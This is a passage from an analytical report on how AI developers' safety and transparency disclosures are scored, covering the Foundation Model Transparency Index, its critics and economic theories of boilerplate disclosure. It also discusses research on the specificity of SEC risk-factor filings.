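Even so, these three indicators are harder to satisfy than one that only checks whether a disclosure is present. Constructed passage A from the first section gives no score, names no expert and describes no safeguard, so it would probably earn none of the three points. Of the 13 companies, only four earned the point for risk evaluation, five for naming outside evaluators and three for the effect of their safeguards. The index also has reproducibility indicators, which require a company to publish its code and prompts so that outsiders could repeat its tests. Only IBM did this for its risk tests, and no company did it for its safeguards.

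On other indicators, a company has been able to earn the point since 2025 by saying that it doesn't have a figure and naming the party that does. On usage data, Anthropic earned three of the five points, though Wan and colleagues call it a leader in this area because it published insights from a million consumer conversations. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, earned all five and IBM earned four, although both companies say they lack information about how heavily their customers use the models and for what. The new rule probably accounts for some of their points. The rule is reasonable in that a reader who learns that a cloud provider holds the missing figure at least knows whom to ask.

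### Adding up unlike things

Every indicator has the same weight, so publishing terms of use earns as much as publishing a risk evaluation. All 13 companies earned the point for terms of use. In the table below, "risks" and "mitigations" are the two groups of indicators most closely related to dangerous-capability evaluations.

| Company | Total (out of 100) | Risks (out of 5) | Mitigations (out of 5) |
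|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 5 | 4 |
| Writer | 72 | 2 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 4 |
| Google | 41 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 4 |

Writer's total is more than double OpenAI's, but it earned four of these ten points and OpenAI earned seven. A company could in theory score 89 without earning any of the ten, or the separate point for disclosing risk thresholds. These weights may suit a reader who cares about copyright or carbon emissions, but one who wants to know how well a company documents its weapons-related tests needs to look at the individual indicators, which the researchers publish, instead of the total.

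A company's total also depends on how much effort it puts into the process. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Part of this gap exists because less open companies are less likely to take part. To gauge this effect, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or downloadable model. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of those six points and the others averaged 3.5, a proportionally much smaller gap. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from information that only the company could have supplied.

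### Why the average rose and then fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The method changed both times, so the rise and fall don't necessarily mean that companies became much more open and then much more secretive.

In 2023, the researchers used only public information. In 2024, they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average. These disclosures account for much of the rise in scores, and they were a real gain for readers. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the index likely contributed to the improvement.

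The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the companies, the indicators and some of the reporting arrangements all changed. Wan and colleagues acknowledge these possible causes but do not divide the fall between them. Their published scores are enough to separate out the change of companies:

| Companies averaged | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 58 | |
| The nine that returned in 2025, with their 2024 scores | about 55 | about −3 |
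| The same nine, with their 2025 scores | 49 | about −6 |
| Those nine and four newcomers in 2025 | 41 | about −8 |

About two-thirds of the 17-point fall therefore comes from scoring a different set of companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new and averaged 21.5. They may well be secretive, but nobody had scored them before, so their low marks are not evidence of a decline.

The returning companies' scores fell by about six points on average. Most of that drop came from Mistral and Anthropic, which submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral alone dropped 37 points. The seven companies that submitted reports in both years fell by less than two points on average, but some of their scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14.

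The researchers also changed the indicators. They kept only nine of the original 100 unchanged, adapted 36 from older ones, and wrote 55 new ones. Some of the adapted indicators are deliberately stricter because the old versions rewarded useless answers. A company could previously earn a point for describing several of its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically targeted in the later stages of training.

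A stricter rule can lower a company's score even if it discloses the same information as the year before. Other changes made points easier to earn, such as the rule about missing information and the limit of five on the data sources a company has to list. Someone would have to score the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators to find how much of the six-point fall in the average comes from the rule changes overall and how much from companies disclosing less.

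Some companies did disclose less. Wan and colleagues compared answers on the nine unchanged indicators, so changes in the rules do not affect the comparison. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and then stopped naming one. Meta had reported training on 16,000 chips of a stated type, but in 2025 it gave only the type and the total hours of use. These cases are good evidence that particular companies withdrew information, but they do not justify reading the 17-point fall as a measure of growing secrecy across the industry.

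### Well-documented models and open models

The index attracted criticism as soon as it appeared. In October 2023, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues published *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* with EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models. They argued that the index defines transparency in a way that suits technology companies. Their central claim is that it measures how well a company documents a commercial product, not how open the company is about its research.

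The critics' clearest example is GPT-4, which scored 48 in the first edition. It received half the points for methods and basic facts about the model, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it made GPT-4. The critics say it should have scored zero by the research community's standards.

In correspondence quoted in the critique, the index's creators pointed out that developers can earn points on six indicators by releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which let anyone run it). The critics found that GPT-4 had earned points on five of those six, although its weights had not been released. They counted only three points out of 100 that specifically reward access to the weights or the training data, which they consider the two most fundamental parts of transparency.

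BLOOM-Z, a model from an international research collaboration called BigScience, lost a point for not reporting who owned the computers it was trained on, although a paper linked from its documentation included this information. It also lost points for not disclosing how it handled user data, which BigScience had no practical way to collect. The index would award such points to a developer that stated it did not store or sell user data. EleutherAI considered it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything they might be accused of.

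The critics' corrected score for BLOOM-Z was 85%. They disclosed that they had worked on the model or belonged to institutions that did, so they had a stake in the result. But their complaint about user data does not depend on the exact score. If one sentence of denial earns several points, a difference between two developers' scores may only show that one of them knew to write that sentence.

They also object to treating discussion of risk as transparency, arguing that a gun company doesn't become more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. This is a good argument against rewarding general warnings, but a much weaker one against rewarding a developer's test results on its own model. Those results are more like a gun company's data on how often its own guns misfire, and outsiders may have no other way to get them.

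The critique's further charge, that the index measures transparency without considering what it is for, seems too harsh. The launch post, AI as Normal Technology's *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?*, asks how companies train their models, how people use them and how much data workers earn, and says that openness about these questions helps keep companies accountable. The problem is that the index gives one total score for all these purposes, though each needs different information.

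Some of the 2025 changes match what the critics wanted. The critics had complained that small developers who rent computers may not know how much energy they use, and such a developer can now earn the point by naming the provider that knows. They had also asked how much scores changed after companies replied, and Wan and colleagues report this. The researchers attribute the new rules to experience with earlier editions and conversations with companies, so the critique may not have caused them.

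Documentation is still different from openness. Developers that released their flagship model's weights scored higher on average in 2025, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged only 30 despite releasing theirs, while Writer kept its weights private and scored 72. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can help with a dangerous task might learn more by running DeepSeek's model than by reading Writer's report.

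### Other ways to record a yes

When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, records a yes in its table of companies' evaluations, it also rates the description's detail as "high" or "moderate". This helps to separate companies that explain a test from those that only mention it, but it requires more judgment. Two people who agree that a company mentions a test may disagree about how detailed the description is, unless the levels come with lists of required facts, as STREAM's half and full points do. The percentage grades for safety frameworks described in the first section require still more judgment, because the grader has to decide whether a developer has justified its approach.

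*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) is about preventing people from using AI to create child sexual abuse material. It audits the documentation of 14 image and video generators, recording only whether child safety is mentioned. A missing mention does not prove that a developer has no safeguards. Deliberately generating child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States even for testing, so developers report either testing harmless stand-ins or avoiding the tests. A developer may also keep quiet about its safeguards because offenders work together to get around them.

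A mention doesn't prove much either, for example when a developer states that it removed abuse images from its training data. Kale and colleagues point out that detection tools are imperfect, and that nobody knows whether removing 99.9% of such images would be enough. A model may also be able to combine things it learned separately. To demonstrate this safely, they trained image generators on pictures of people with blonde hair and separate pictures of people wearing glasses. The models could then produce blonde people wearing glasses, although no training picture showed both. In the same way, a model might combine ordinary pictures of children with adult pornography.

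Kale and colleagues nevertheless want lawmakers to make developers disclose whether they filtered their training data for abuse material. This is a sensible use of a yes/no question because regulators would learn from a "no" that the developer had skipped a basic precaution, even though a "yes" wouldn't show how well the filter worked.

Evaluation Cards, the reporting scheme from Reuel and colleagues, automates the count. Its fields are based on 52 papers on how to evaluate AI, and software fills them in from existing databases and documents. The median of 10.7% may be low partly because the software missed information that was there.

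The scheme leaves out decisions that published documents seldom record, such as commitments testers make before a test begins. A card could therefore be 100% complete without showing whether the developer chose its threshold before seeing the score. Reuel and colleagues present completeness alongside separate signals for whether others could repeat the test, who reported the result, and whether it is comparable with other results. They also warn that developers may present completeness as rigor, although a fully documented test can still be a bad one.

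### What yes/no scoring does well

Presence indicators have large practical advantages. The first is that they take relatively little labor. Reuel and colleagues apply their scheme to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and no team of experts could grade that many by hand. The transparency index is slower, at about a year per edition including the design of the indicators, but it produces 1,300 separate judgments that anyone can look up and dispute.

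Raters also tend to agree on them. In 2025, the two scorers gave the same answer in 89.4% of cases, up from 85.3% in 2024 and 85.2% in 2023. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most answers are "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Companies' replies raised the average by 9.71 points to 40.69, so about 31% of the initial answers were "yes". Two people who each said "yes" at random 31% of the time would agree in $0.31^2 + 0.69^2 \approx 57\%$ of cases. This gives a kappa of about 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is a rough estimate, because it pools companies with very different scores, but it suggests that the raters were applying the rules in much the same way.

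Reuel and colleagues report even higher kappas, from 0.865 to 0.895, but these measure how consistently two reviewers sorted the recommendations in the papers they read, not how accurately the finished scheme scores a document.

Presence indicators are most valuable for showing what companies leave out. No company in the 2025 index disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, although a model that has already seen the questions can get an inflated score. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models. A reader going through system cards one at a time could easily miss these omissions.

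An index can also lead companies to refuse disclosure openly instead of staying silent. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 indicators, beginning "This information is proprietary and not disclosed publicly". Amazon acknowledged not disclosing information on 33 indicators and Google on 30, sometimes with a reason specific to the subject. Anthropic's repeated sentence is boilerplate, but it at least shows that the information is missing because the company chose to withhold it.

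Some companies respond to transparency indices by publishing more. An earlier review found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protect their models' weights from theft, despite promising the US government to take security measures. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies earned the point for disclosing such measures, and Wan and colleagues say the index prompted some of those disclosures.

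However, a "no" can be wrong if the search missed a disclosure. For the six companies that did not submit reports, the AI agent found relevant information that the human team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the team found information that the agent had missed on an average of eight. Researchers combined the two searches before scoring, but both could have missed the same document. A "no" is therefore more reliable when the company has seen it and did not correct it than when the company never replied.

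### Checking an index against another measure

Agreement between raters shows that they interpret the same words in the same way, but not that readers learn more from a company with 70 points than from one with 40. Testing that would require an independent measure of informativeness. For example, researchers could give each company's documents to a different group of people and compare how well the groups predict the results of that company's models on new tests. None of the designs described here appears to include such a check.

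The transparency index can be crudely compared with STREAM for three companies, because Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade reports on nearly the same models. In their audit, OpenAI's best-documented test scored highest, followed by Anthropic's and then Google's. Google also came last on the index's five risk indicators, with one point to OpenAI's and Anthropic's three each.

This agreement is mildly encouraging, but two unrelated rankings of three companies would put the same one last a third of the time by chance. The methods also share an author, Rishi Bommasani, and Wan and colleagues cite STREAM as a source for their evaluation indicators. The agreement disappears if we use the index's total score, which puts Google six points ahead of OpenAI.

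## Why a disclosure score can rise while information does not

A coverage score can rise without readers learning more. The theories that best explain this predate system cards and come from work on markets, teachers' pay, schools and hospitals. They rest on different assumptions, so they make different predictions about which developers will write boilerplate and what would make those developers stop.

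### What a mention tells a reader

A reader learns from a statement only if a careful developer is more likely to make it than a careless one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer tested its model thoroughly rather than cursorily. The chances in the two middle columns below are invented.

| What the reader finds | Chance if testing was thorough | Chance if testing was cursory | New estimate that testing was thorough |
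|---|---|---|---|
| A mention of elicitation | 98% | 90% | 52% |
| No mention | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| A full numerical report | 70% | 10% | 88% |
| No full report | 30% | 90% | 25% |

With a starting estimate of 50%, Bayes' rule reduces to dividing the chance in thorough cases by the sum of the two chances. For the mention, this gives

$$\frac{0.98}{0.98+0.90}\approx 52\%.$$

The mention raises the reader's estimate by 2 points, while its absence lowers it by 33. Changes have to be lopsided like this when almost every developer passes, because the possible new estimates, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the starting estimate. Here a mention appears 94% of the time, so many small rises balance a few large falls. Readers therefore learn from presence indicators mainly when a developer fails them. Even a failure tells them nothing if careful developers are as likely as careless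 ones to forget the item.

Checking for a full report is useful whether or not one is found, because the result moves the estimate by an average of 30 points, up or down, compared with 4 points when checking for a mention.

Even if ten mentions were independent pieces of evidence, each with the probabilities in the table, together they would raise the estimate only to 70%, below the 88% for a single full report. In practice they are not independent, because a developer working through a checklist will include all ten.

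Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal "neutral" if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, so it doesn't change any reader's estimate. Boilerplate such as "we used state-of-the-art elicitation" comes close to this, because careless and thorough developers can both write it in a few seconds. A full report is more informative because it is harder for a careless developer to produce. Economists call this signalling, and their standard example is Michael Spence's model of education, in which talented workers get more schooling than others to show employers their ability. A thorough developer already has the question counts and settings in its files, while a careless one would have to run the missing tests or make up the results, which its own staff could expose.

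The calculation assumes that the reader knows roughly how often each kind of developer writes each kind of statement. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, raises this point about Spence's later work on warranties, where buyers need to know how warranties relate to quality. Readers of system cards have only a handful of developers to learn from and seldom find out which ones tested well.

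Someone with inside access to several developers could check this explanation by grading each developer's testing and then reading its system cards. If the explanation is right, good and bad testers should mention their testing about equally often, but the good ones should give numerical details much more often. If the bad testers published just as many details, the case for adequacy criteria would be much weaker.

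### Ten items and a limited budget

The signalling calculation takes the documents as given, but developers write them knowing that somebody will score them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. They open with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing for the basic skills on the test. Some teachers may also cheat, as a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, did when she passed test answers to her geography students to improve her own performance rating.

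A small invented example carries the problem over to system cards. A checklist has ten items, and the team writing the card has ten days. Mentioning an item takes one day and reporting it adequately takes four. An adequate report also counts as a mention. These are the sensible ways to spend all ten days:

| Adequate reports | Bare mentions | Items left blank | Score if any mention earns 1 | Score if a mention earns 0.2 and an adequate report earns 1 |
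|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2.4 |

Under the presence score, the team scores highest with ten mentions and no adequate reports, because an adequate report takes as long as four mentions and earns only one point. Under the second scheme, the team scores highest with two adequate reports and two mentions, which leaves six items blank and would lower its presence score from 10 to 4.

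The weights matter more than giving partial credit. An adequate report takes four times as long as a mention, so it has to earn more than four times as many points. If a bare mention earned half a point, ten mentions would score 5 and the last row would score only 3. STREAM's half points avoid this problem because a bare mention does not earn one.

Even with better weights, the team can still choose which two items to report well, and it will choose the easiest. If an adequate account of the biological tests took eight days, it would earn 0.125 points a day, less than a bare mention earns, and the team would never write it. An index meant to prioritize dangerous capabilities has to give them more weight.

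The example depends on a tight budget. With 40 days, the team could report all ten items adequately. But under a presence score it would reach full marks after ten days, and using the other 30 would not raise its score.

Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a stronger conclusion for some jobs. They consider a homeowner who can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without at least some of that unmeasured care, the homeowner should pay a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality. By analogy, a presence score could be worse than no score.

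That conclusion assumes that the contractor is willing to do some careful work without a bonus, and that time spent on one part of the job leaves less for the other. The first assumption seems reasonable for safety staff, many of whom care about the subject. The second is more doubtful for disclosure. Since a few sentences satisfy many of STREAM's criteria, a developer that has already done the testing can report it adequately with little more effort than mentioning it would take. The conflict is greatest when the developer hasn't yet run the test.

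If the multitask explanation is right, scored items should become more common once a presence score gains influence, while unscored details in the same documents level off or disappear. The disclosures that companies added in response to the transparency index fit the first half of this prediction. Testing the second half would require counting the details that the index ignored. If those increased just as fast, that would count against the explanation.

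### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy that any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Many people know Goodhart's law in a broader form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim in the same decade, that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor.

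The signalling calculation can illustrate Goodhart's law by comparing disclosures before and after scoring begins. Suppose thorough and cursory developers are equally common, and that before anyone scored system cards, 80% of thorough developers and 40% of cursory ones mentioned elicitation. A mention would then have raised a reader's estimate that a developer was thorough from 50% to 67%. Once scoring begins, the shares mentioning elicitation rise to 98% and 90%, as in the first table. Average coverage of this item rises from 60% to 94%, while the average change in a reader's estimate falls from 20 percentage points to 4.

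Campbell's law also covers damage to the work itself. A developer might run a quick, uninformative test just to fill a field, using staff who could have improved a better test. Readers then lose information, and the model gets less scrutiny.

Neither law explains how the damage occurs or how fast, and the words "tend to" make both hard to refute. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is more useful here because its assumptions can be shown to be false. Signalling theory also suggests that a regularity might survive pressure when the measured thing is hard for careless developers to fake.

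### Why silence should look bad

An older economic argument seems to imply that boilerplate should hardly exist. Grossman imagines a seller with a box that could hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, cannot lie about it, and can print it on the label for free. If the label reads "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If the label is blank, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Sellers foresee this, so they disclose the exact number. Economists call this process unravelling.

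Milgrom reaches the same result for a seller who can be as vague as he likes but cannot say anything false. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything missing is unfavourable. The buyer might also infer that a product that "meets or exceeds" a standard does not exceed it by much. Similarly, someone who reads that a model "fell below our threshold" could assume that it was only just below.

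Unravelling needs demanding conditions. Buyers must be able to check a statement cheaply, and they must know that the seller has the information. It also breaks down if disclosure is expensive. In *Discretionary Disclosure*, a 1983 paper, the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost to it. In a simplified version with apples, suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, each apple is worth a dollar, and a label costs $c$ dollars. If sellers with fewer than $t$ apples leave the label blank, buyers will pay the average value of those boxes, $t/2$. A seller with exactly $t$ apples is indifferent between labelling and silence, so

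$$t-c=\frac{t}{2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad t=2c.$$

If a label costs \$10, sellers with fewer than 20 apples stay silent. If it costs \$30, sellers with fewer than 60 stay silent, and a blank label is a much weaker sign of a bad box. Richarson (2001) summarizes the general result in *Discretionary Disclosure*, a note extending this work, as showing that the higher the cost, the better the news has to be before a firm will disclose it. He also reports Verrecchia's later result that firms disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more.

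Much of this cost comes from competitors. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, a 1986 paper, defines proprietary information as information that reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows if disclosed. For an AI developer, this could include its computing budget or an elicitation method that a rival could copy. The number of questions in a virology test is much less likely to qualify.

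The cost explanation therefore predicts that developers will be vaguest about the details rivals want. Evidence from company filings, covered in the next section, links high proprietary costs to less specific writing. Zhu points out in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on the model, that these costs can fall over time. Developers should therefore be more willing to publish details about old models than new ones. The explanation fails wherever developers omit harmless details as often as sensitive ones. For example, it does not explain well why Google omitted human scores that were already public.

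### How vague wording escapes the penalty for silence

Grossman's example of an unhelpful claim is a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." Nobody can check this, mainly because it lacks detail, such as what "best" means. A developer's claim of "state-of-the-art elicitation" has the same defect. No later discovery about the tests would clearly prove it false, so the developer risks little by printing it.

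In Grossman's model, buyers treat a claim that the seller won't guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. A sceptical reader can treat boilerplate the same way. But a presence indicator gives a vague claim the same point as an exact one, which removes the penalty for silence that would have pushed developers towards exact statements.

Vague wording can also hide whether there was anything to disclose. A developer that writes "experts reviewed the results" may have a detailed review that it prefers to withhold, or it may have had one short conversation. Milgrom's result assumes that the buyer can detect withholding. He suggests studying cases where the buyer can't verify what the seller knows, but doesn't do so in that paper. If many developers had no detailed review to publish, a reader couldn't conclude that a developer that published none was hiding a bad one.

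Long documents are also a problem because readers may not have time for every result. Milgrom considers a seller with many pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only a few, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable ones. The buyer, knowing this, assumes that every omitted result is no better than the worst one reported. A reader who has time for only four of a developer's 12 tests should assume the same if the developer chose the four in the summary.

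A duty to report everything would not solve the whole problem, because the developer also chooses what to test. Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who must by law report an investigation in full to a judge, but who decides how to investigate. Both start with a 30% estimate that the defendant is guilty. Suppose the prosecutor picks an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. It will produce incriminating results in

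$$0.3+0.7\times\frac{3}{7}=60\%$$

of cases. After such a result, the chance of guilt is exactly 50%. A judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence will therefore convict 60% of defendants, although only 30% are guilty and the prosecutor has hidden nothing. A developer could likewise choose a test that even a dangerous model would often fail, then publish every detail of it. Readers could notice only if the report explained why the developer chose that test and what its results could rule out.

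### Forms that stand apart from the work

The economic explanations assume that a developer chooses its words by weighing what it stands to gain or lose. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, describe a less calculated process in which organizations adopt the departments, procedures and programmes that their society regards as proper. They do so because it makes them look legitimate and helps them survive, whether or not it improves their work.

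The forms often fit the work badly because general rules are applied to particular cases. If managers enforced the rules strictly, inspection would expose every mismatch. Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations instead separate their visible structure from their daily activity, which they call decoupling. Organizations make goals vague, leave decisions to professionals, and turn inspection into ceremony. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore data on cure rates.

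Outsiders such as accrediting bodies, trustees and government agencies often accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because this is more comfortable than inspecting the work. An index that awards a point for the words "external red-teaming" would be an example of this.

Decoupling is most likely where outsiders have difficulty judging an organization's output. Meyer and Rowan give research and development units, schools and government bureaucracies as examples. Safety testing seems to be another, because an unsafe model may, by luck, cause no disaster. Research on sustainability reports has found similar symbolic reporting.

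The distinctive prediction is that organizations in an industry will publish similar documents but differ in what they do. System cards would share section headings even when the tests vary greatly in quality, and even developers that nobody scores would adopt those headings. The prediction would be wrong if inspectors found that developers with similar cards tested in similar ways, or that the published results regularly determined whether a model was released.

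Meyer and Rowan also expect such organizations to minimize outside inspection. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had restricted access, which is consistent with this expectation. However, Anthropic gave a METR team access close to an employee's, which counts against it, at least for that company.

### Who writes boilerplate and what would stop it

| Explanation | Who should write the most boilerplate | Remedy that should work |
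|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Developers whose testing was too thin to yield details | Ask for details that are expensive to produce without doing the work |
| Multitask incentives | Developers under pressure from presence scores and short of staff time | Change the weights, or stop publishing the score |
| Disclosure costs | Developers with the most to lose from rivals, mainly on sensitive items | Let an independent body check the details in confidence |
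| Decoupling | Developers that need public legitimacy and face little inspection | Inspect the testing and how it affects decisions |

These explanations can all be partly true. In *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia treats a comprehensive theory of disclosure as still to be built, and proposes starting with how disclosure reduces the information gap between firms and investors.

Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by observing how developers respond when an index replaces its presence indicators with adequacy criteria. If incentives were the main problem, most developers would start giving details, beginning with those easiest to provide. If disclosure costs were the main problem, they would add harmless details and accept low marks on the sensitive ones. If decoupling were the main problem, they would add numbers to their cards without changing their testing or launch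 decisions, which could look like success from outside.

The remedies can also interfere with each other. Confidential review lets a developer protect its secrets, but where disclosure is decoupled from practice, the review may become another formality. Dropping a presence score would give staff who want to do better work time to do it, but it would also remove the blank fields that expose careless developers.

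### When a checklist starts real work

This may be too pessimistic about checklists. An item such as "Did an outside expert review the answer key?" could prompt a manager to notice that nobody had and to hire an expert. The first disclosure might be a single vague sentence, but the company would now have someone responsible for the subject who might want to do the job properly.

Meyer and Rowan argue that the confidence created by ceremony "is in no way fraudulent", because people who publicly commit themselves to a form also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. They offer no measurements to support this, and they take no position on whether decoupled organizations are less effective overall.

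In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus for teaching basic skills can also improve the teaching of higher-order thinking if the first makes the second easier. Economists call such tasks complements, and they call tasks that compete for the same effort substitutes. The dispute about checklists is largely about whether mentioning a test and doing it well are complements or substitutes. They are probably complements for a developer with no testing programme, since having to mention a test means somebody has to start one. For a developer with an experienced team and a launch next week, filling in another form probably takes time from testing.

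Published documents cannot show whether safety practices improved along with disclosure. The transparency index prompted disclosures about how models' weights are protected, for example, but those disclosures do not show whether the protection improved.

An index could help test whether its checklist changes safety work or only disclosures by drawing up 20 new indicators, announcing a random ten a year in advance, and keeping the rest secret. Reviewers with inside access would then compare test logs, staff time and launch decisions from before and after the announcement. If testing improved more on the announced subjects and did not get worse on the others, the checklist would have led developers to do more real safety work. If only the wording of disclosures improved, decoupling would be the better explanation. If testing on the secret subjects declined, the checklist would have drawn effort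 away from them, as the multitask model predicts. The reviewers would have to keep the secret list from the developers, and with so few companies, a small effect would be hard to detect.

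## Boilerplate risk factors in company filings

Researchers have few system cards to study but a long record of company filings. Since December 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to describe "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky" in Item 1A of their annual reports. Before that, only companies preparing a public offering had to include such a section. Thousands of companies write about similar dangers every year, and they can choose how precise to be because they do not have to quantify their risks.

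The SEC has repeatedly asked for less generic text. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) gives an example from the 2009 financial year. Eagle Materials, which makes building materials, had warned that economic and market conditions might affect the value of its pension assets. An SEC official replied that it was "not readily apparent why such risk would be unique to you".

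Risk sections often exceed 20 pages, according to Duke University's *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* (2022). In 2020 the SEC changed its rules to address increasingly lengthy and generic disclosures, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* (2021). Any company with a risk section longer than 15 pages must now add a summary of at most two pages. *Risk Factor Length Still Not Decreasing but Holding Stable* (2023) reports that large companies' risk sections kept growing after the change and levelled off only in 2023.

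### Counting risk words

Early studies measured how much companies wrote about risk. Campbell and colleagues (2014) counted the words in Item 1A that appeared in a dictionary of risk terms. Kravet and Muslu (2013) counted sentences containing words that express uncertainty and tracked how the count changed from year to year. Hope and colleagues summarize both studies. Companies with heavy debts wrote more about debt, those with low taxes wrote more about tax, and those with volatile shares wrote more about risks specific to them.

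Campbell and colleagues also found that companies with more risk words later had more volatile shares and higher betas (a measure of how strongly a share moves with the market). This held after they controlled for past volatility and beta, so the sections contained some information about risk. The finding doesn't show that investors learned this information from the sections, since they could have heard about the same problems elsewhere. A dictionary-based count also rises when a company repeats a warning, even an empty one.

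In Kravet and Muslu's study, companies that added more sentences about uncertainty had heavier trading in the three days around the filing and more volatile share prices afterward. They concluded that longer risk disclosures make investors see a company as riskier. They compared each company with itself a year earlier, which removed differences between companies that stay the same over time. But companies tend to add warnings when business is going badly, so investors may have been reacting to the bad year instead of the new sentences.

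### Counting names and figures

Hope and colleagues wanted to know how precisely a company describes a risk once it has decided to mention it. They defined

$$\text{Specificity}=\frac{\text{number of specific words in Item 1A}}{\text{number of words in Item 1A, without filler words}}.$$

Specific words belong to seven categories: people, places, organizations, percentages, amounts of money, times and dates. Software from Stanford finds them automatically. In the two example sentences the paper uses to show how the count works, the filler words are "our", "on", "for" and "of".

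| Sentence | Specific words | Words without filler | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" | 2 (China, Microsoft) | 6 | 33% |
| "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier" | 0 | 7 | 0% |

Real risk sections are much closer to the second sentence. Across 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011, their average Specificity was about 5%, compared with 19% for the rest of the report. Part of the gap arises because a company can't discuss its sales without giving figures. Over the same period, the average risk section grew from 4,193 words to 6,051. Companies added specific details, but the rest of the text grew faster, so Specificity fell from 5.57% to 5.22%.

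To check the measure, Hope and colleagues asked accounting students to rate 95 risk sections from 1 ("not specific at all") to 5 ("very specific"). The students' ratings correlated with the software's scores at 0.51, which they consider high, but this means the scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. The instructions also included sample sentences in which each extra name or percentage earned a higher mark, so the students had learned to look for roughly what the software counts. The test is stronger evidence that the software detects specific details than that those details make a risk section useful.

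### How investors and analysts responded

Hope and colleagues then measured how far each company's shares moved in the three trading days around the filing, after subtracting the expected movement. They ignored the direction of the movement because a precise warning can be better or worse than investors had feared.

More specific sections went with larger moves. The effect was statistically significant but small. An increase of one standard deviation in Specificity went with an extra 0.08 percentage points of movement, when the average move was 4%. Trading volume was also about 2% higher, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. With the measure split in two, the link was highly significant for figures and dates. For names of people, places and organizations, it was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

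Companies that write specific risk sections may simply have shares that move more. The study tested this by comparing each company's Specificity in its 2006 report with its share movements from 2001 to 2004, before the rule existed. It found no significant relationship and interprets this as evidence that the text itself matters. However, the test was imprecise. Its estimate was 0.0115 with a standard error of about 0.020, giving a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.05. The main estimate of 0.0267 is well within that range, so the test can't rule out an underlying difference between companies large enough to explain the whole result.

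The evidence from analysts bears more directly on understanding. Since 2007, Morgan Stanley has required its analysts to give an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of each share as well as a central one. If the central value is \$100 and the other two are \$130 and \$70, the spread is 60%, which is close to the average in the study. An analyst who judges risk well will give wide spreads to the shares whose prices end up furthest from the central value.

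Hope and colleagues collected 627 such forecasts for companies whose risk sections ranked in the most specific or least specific fifth. Wider spreads were associated with larger forecast errors among companies with specific risk sections, but there was no significant link among those with vague ones. This suggests that analysts could tell which companies were hard to predict only when the companies had given them specific details. However, the forecasts all come from one bank, and companies that write precisely may also be in businesses that are easier to analyse.

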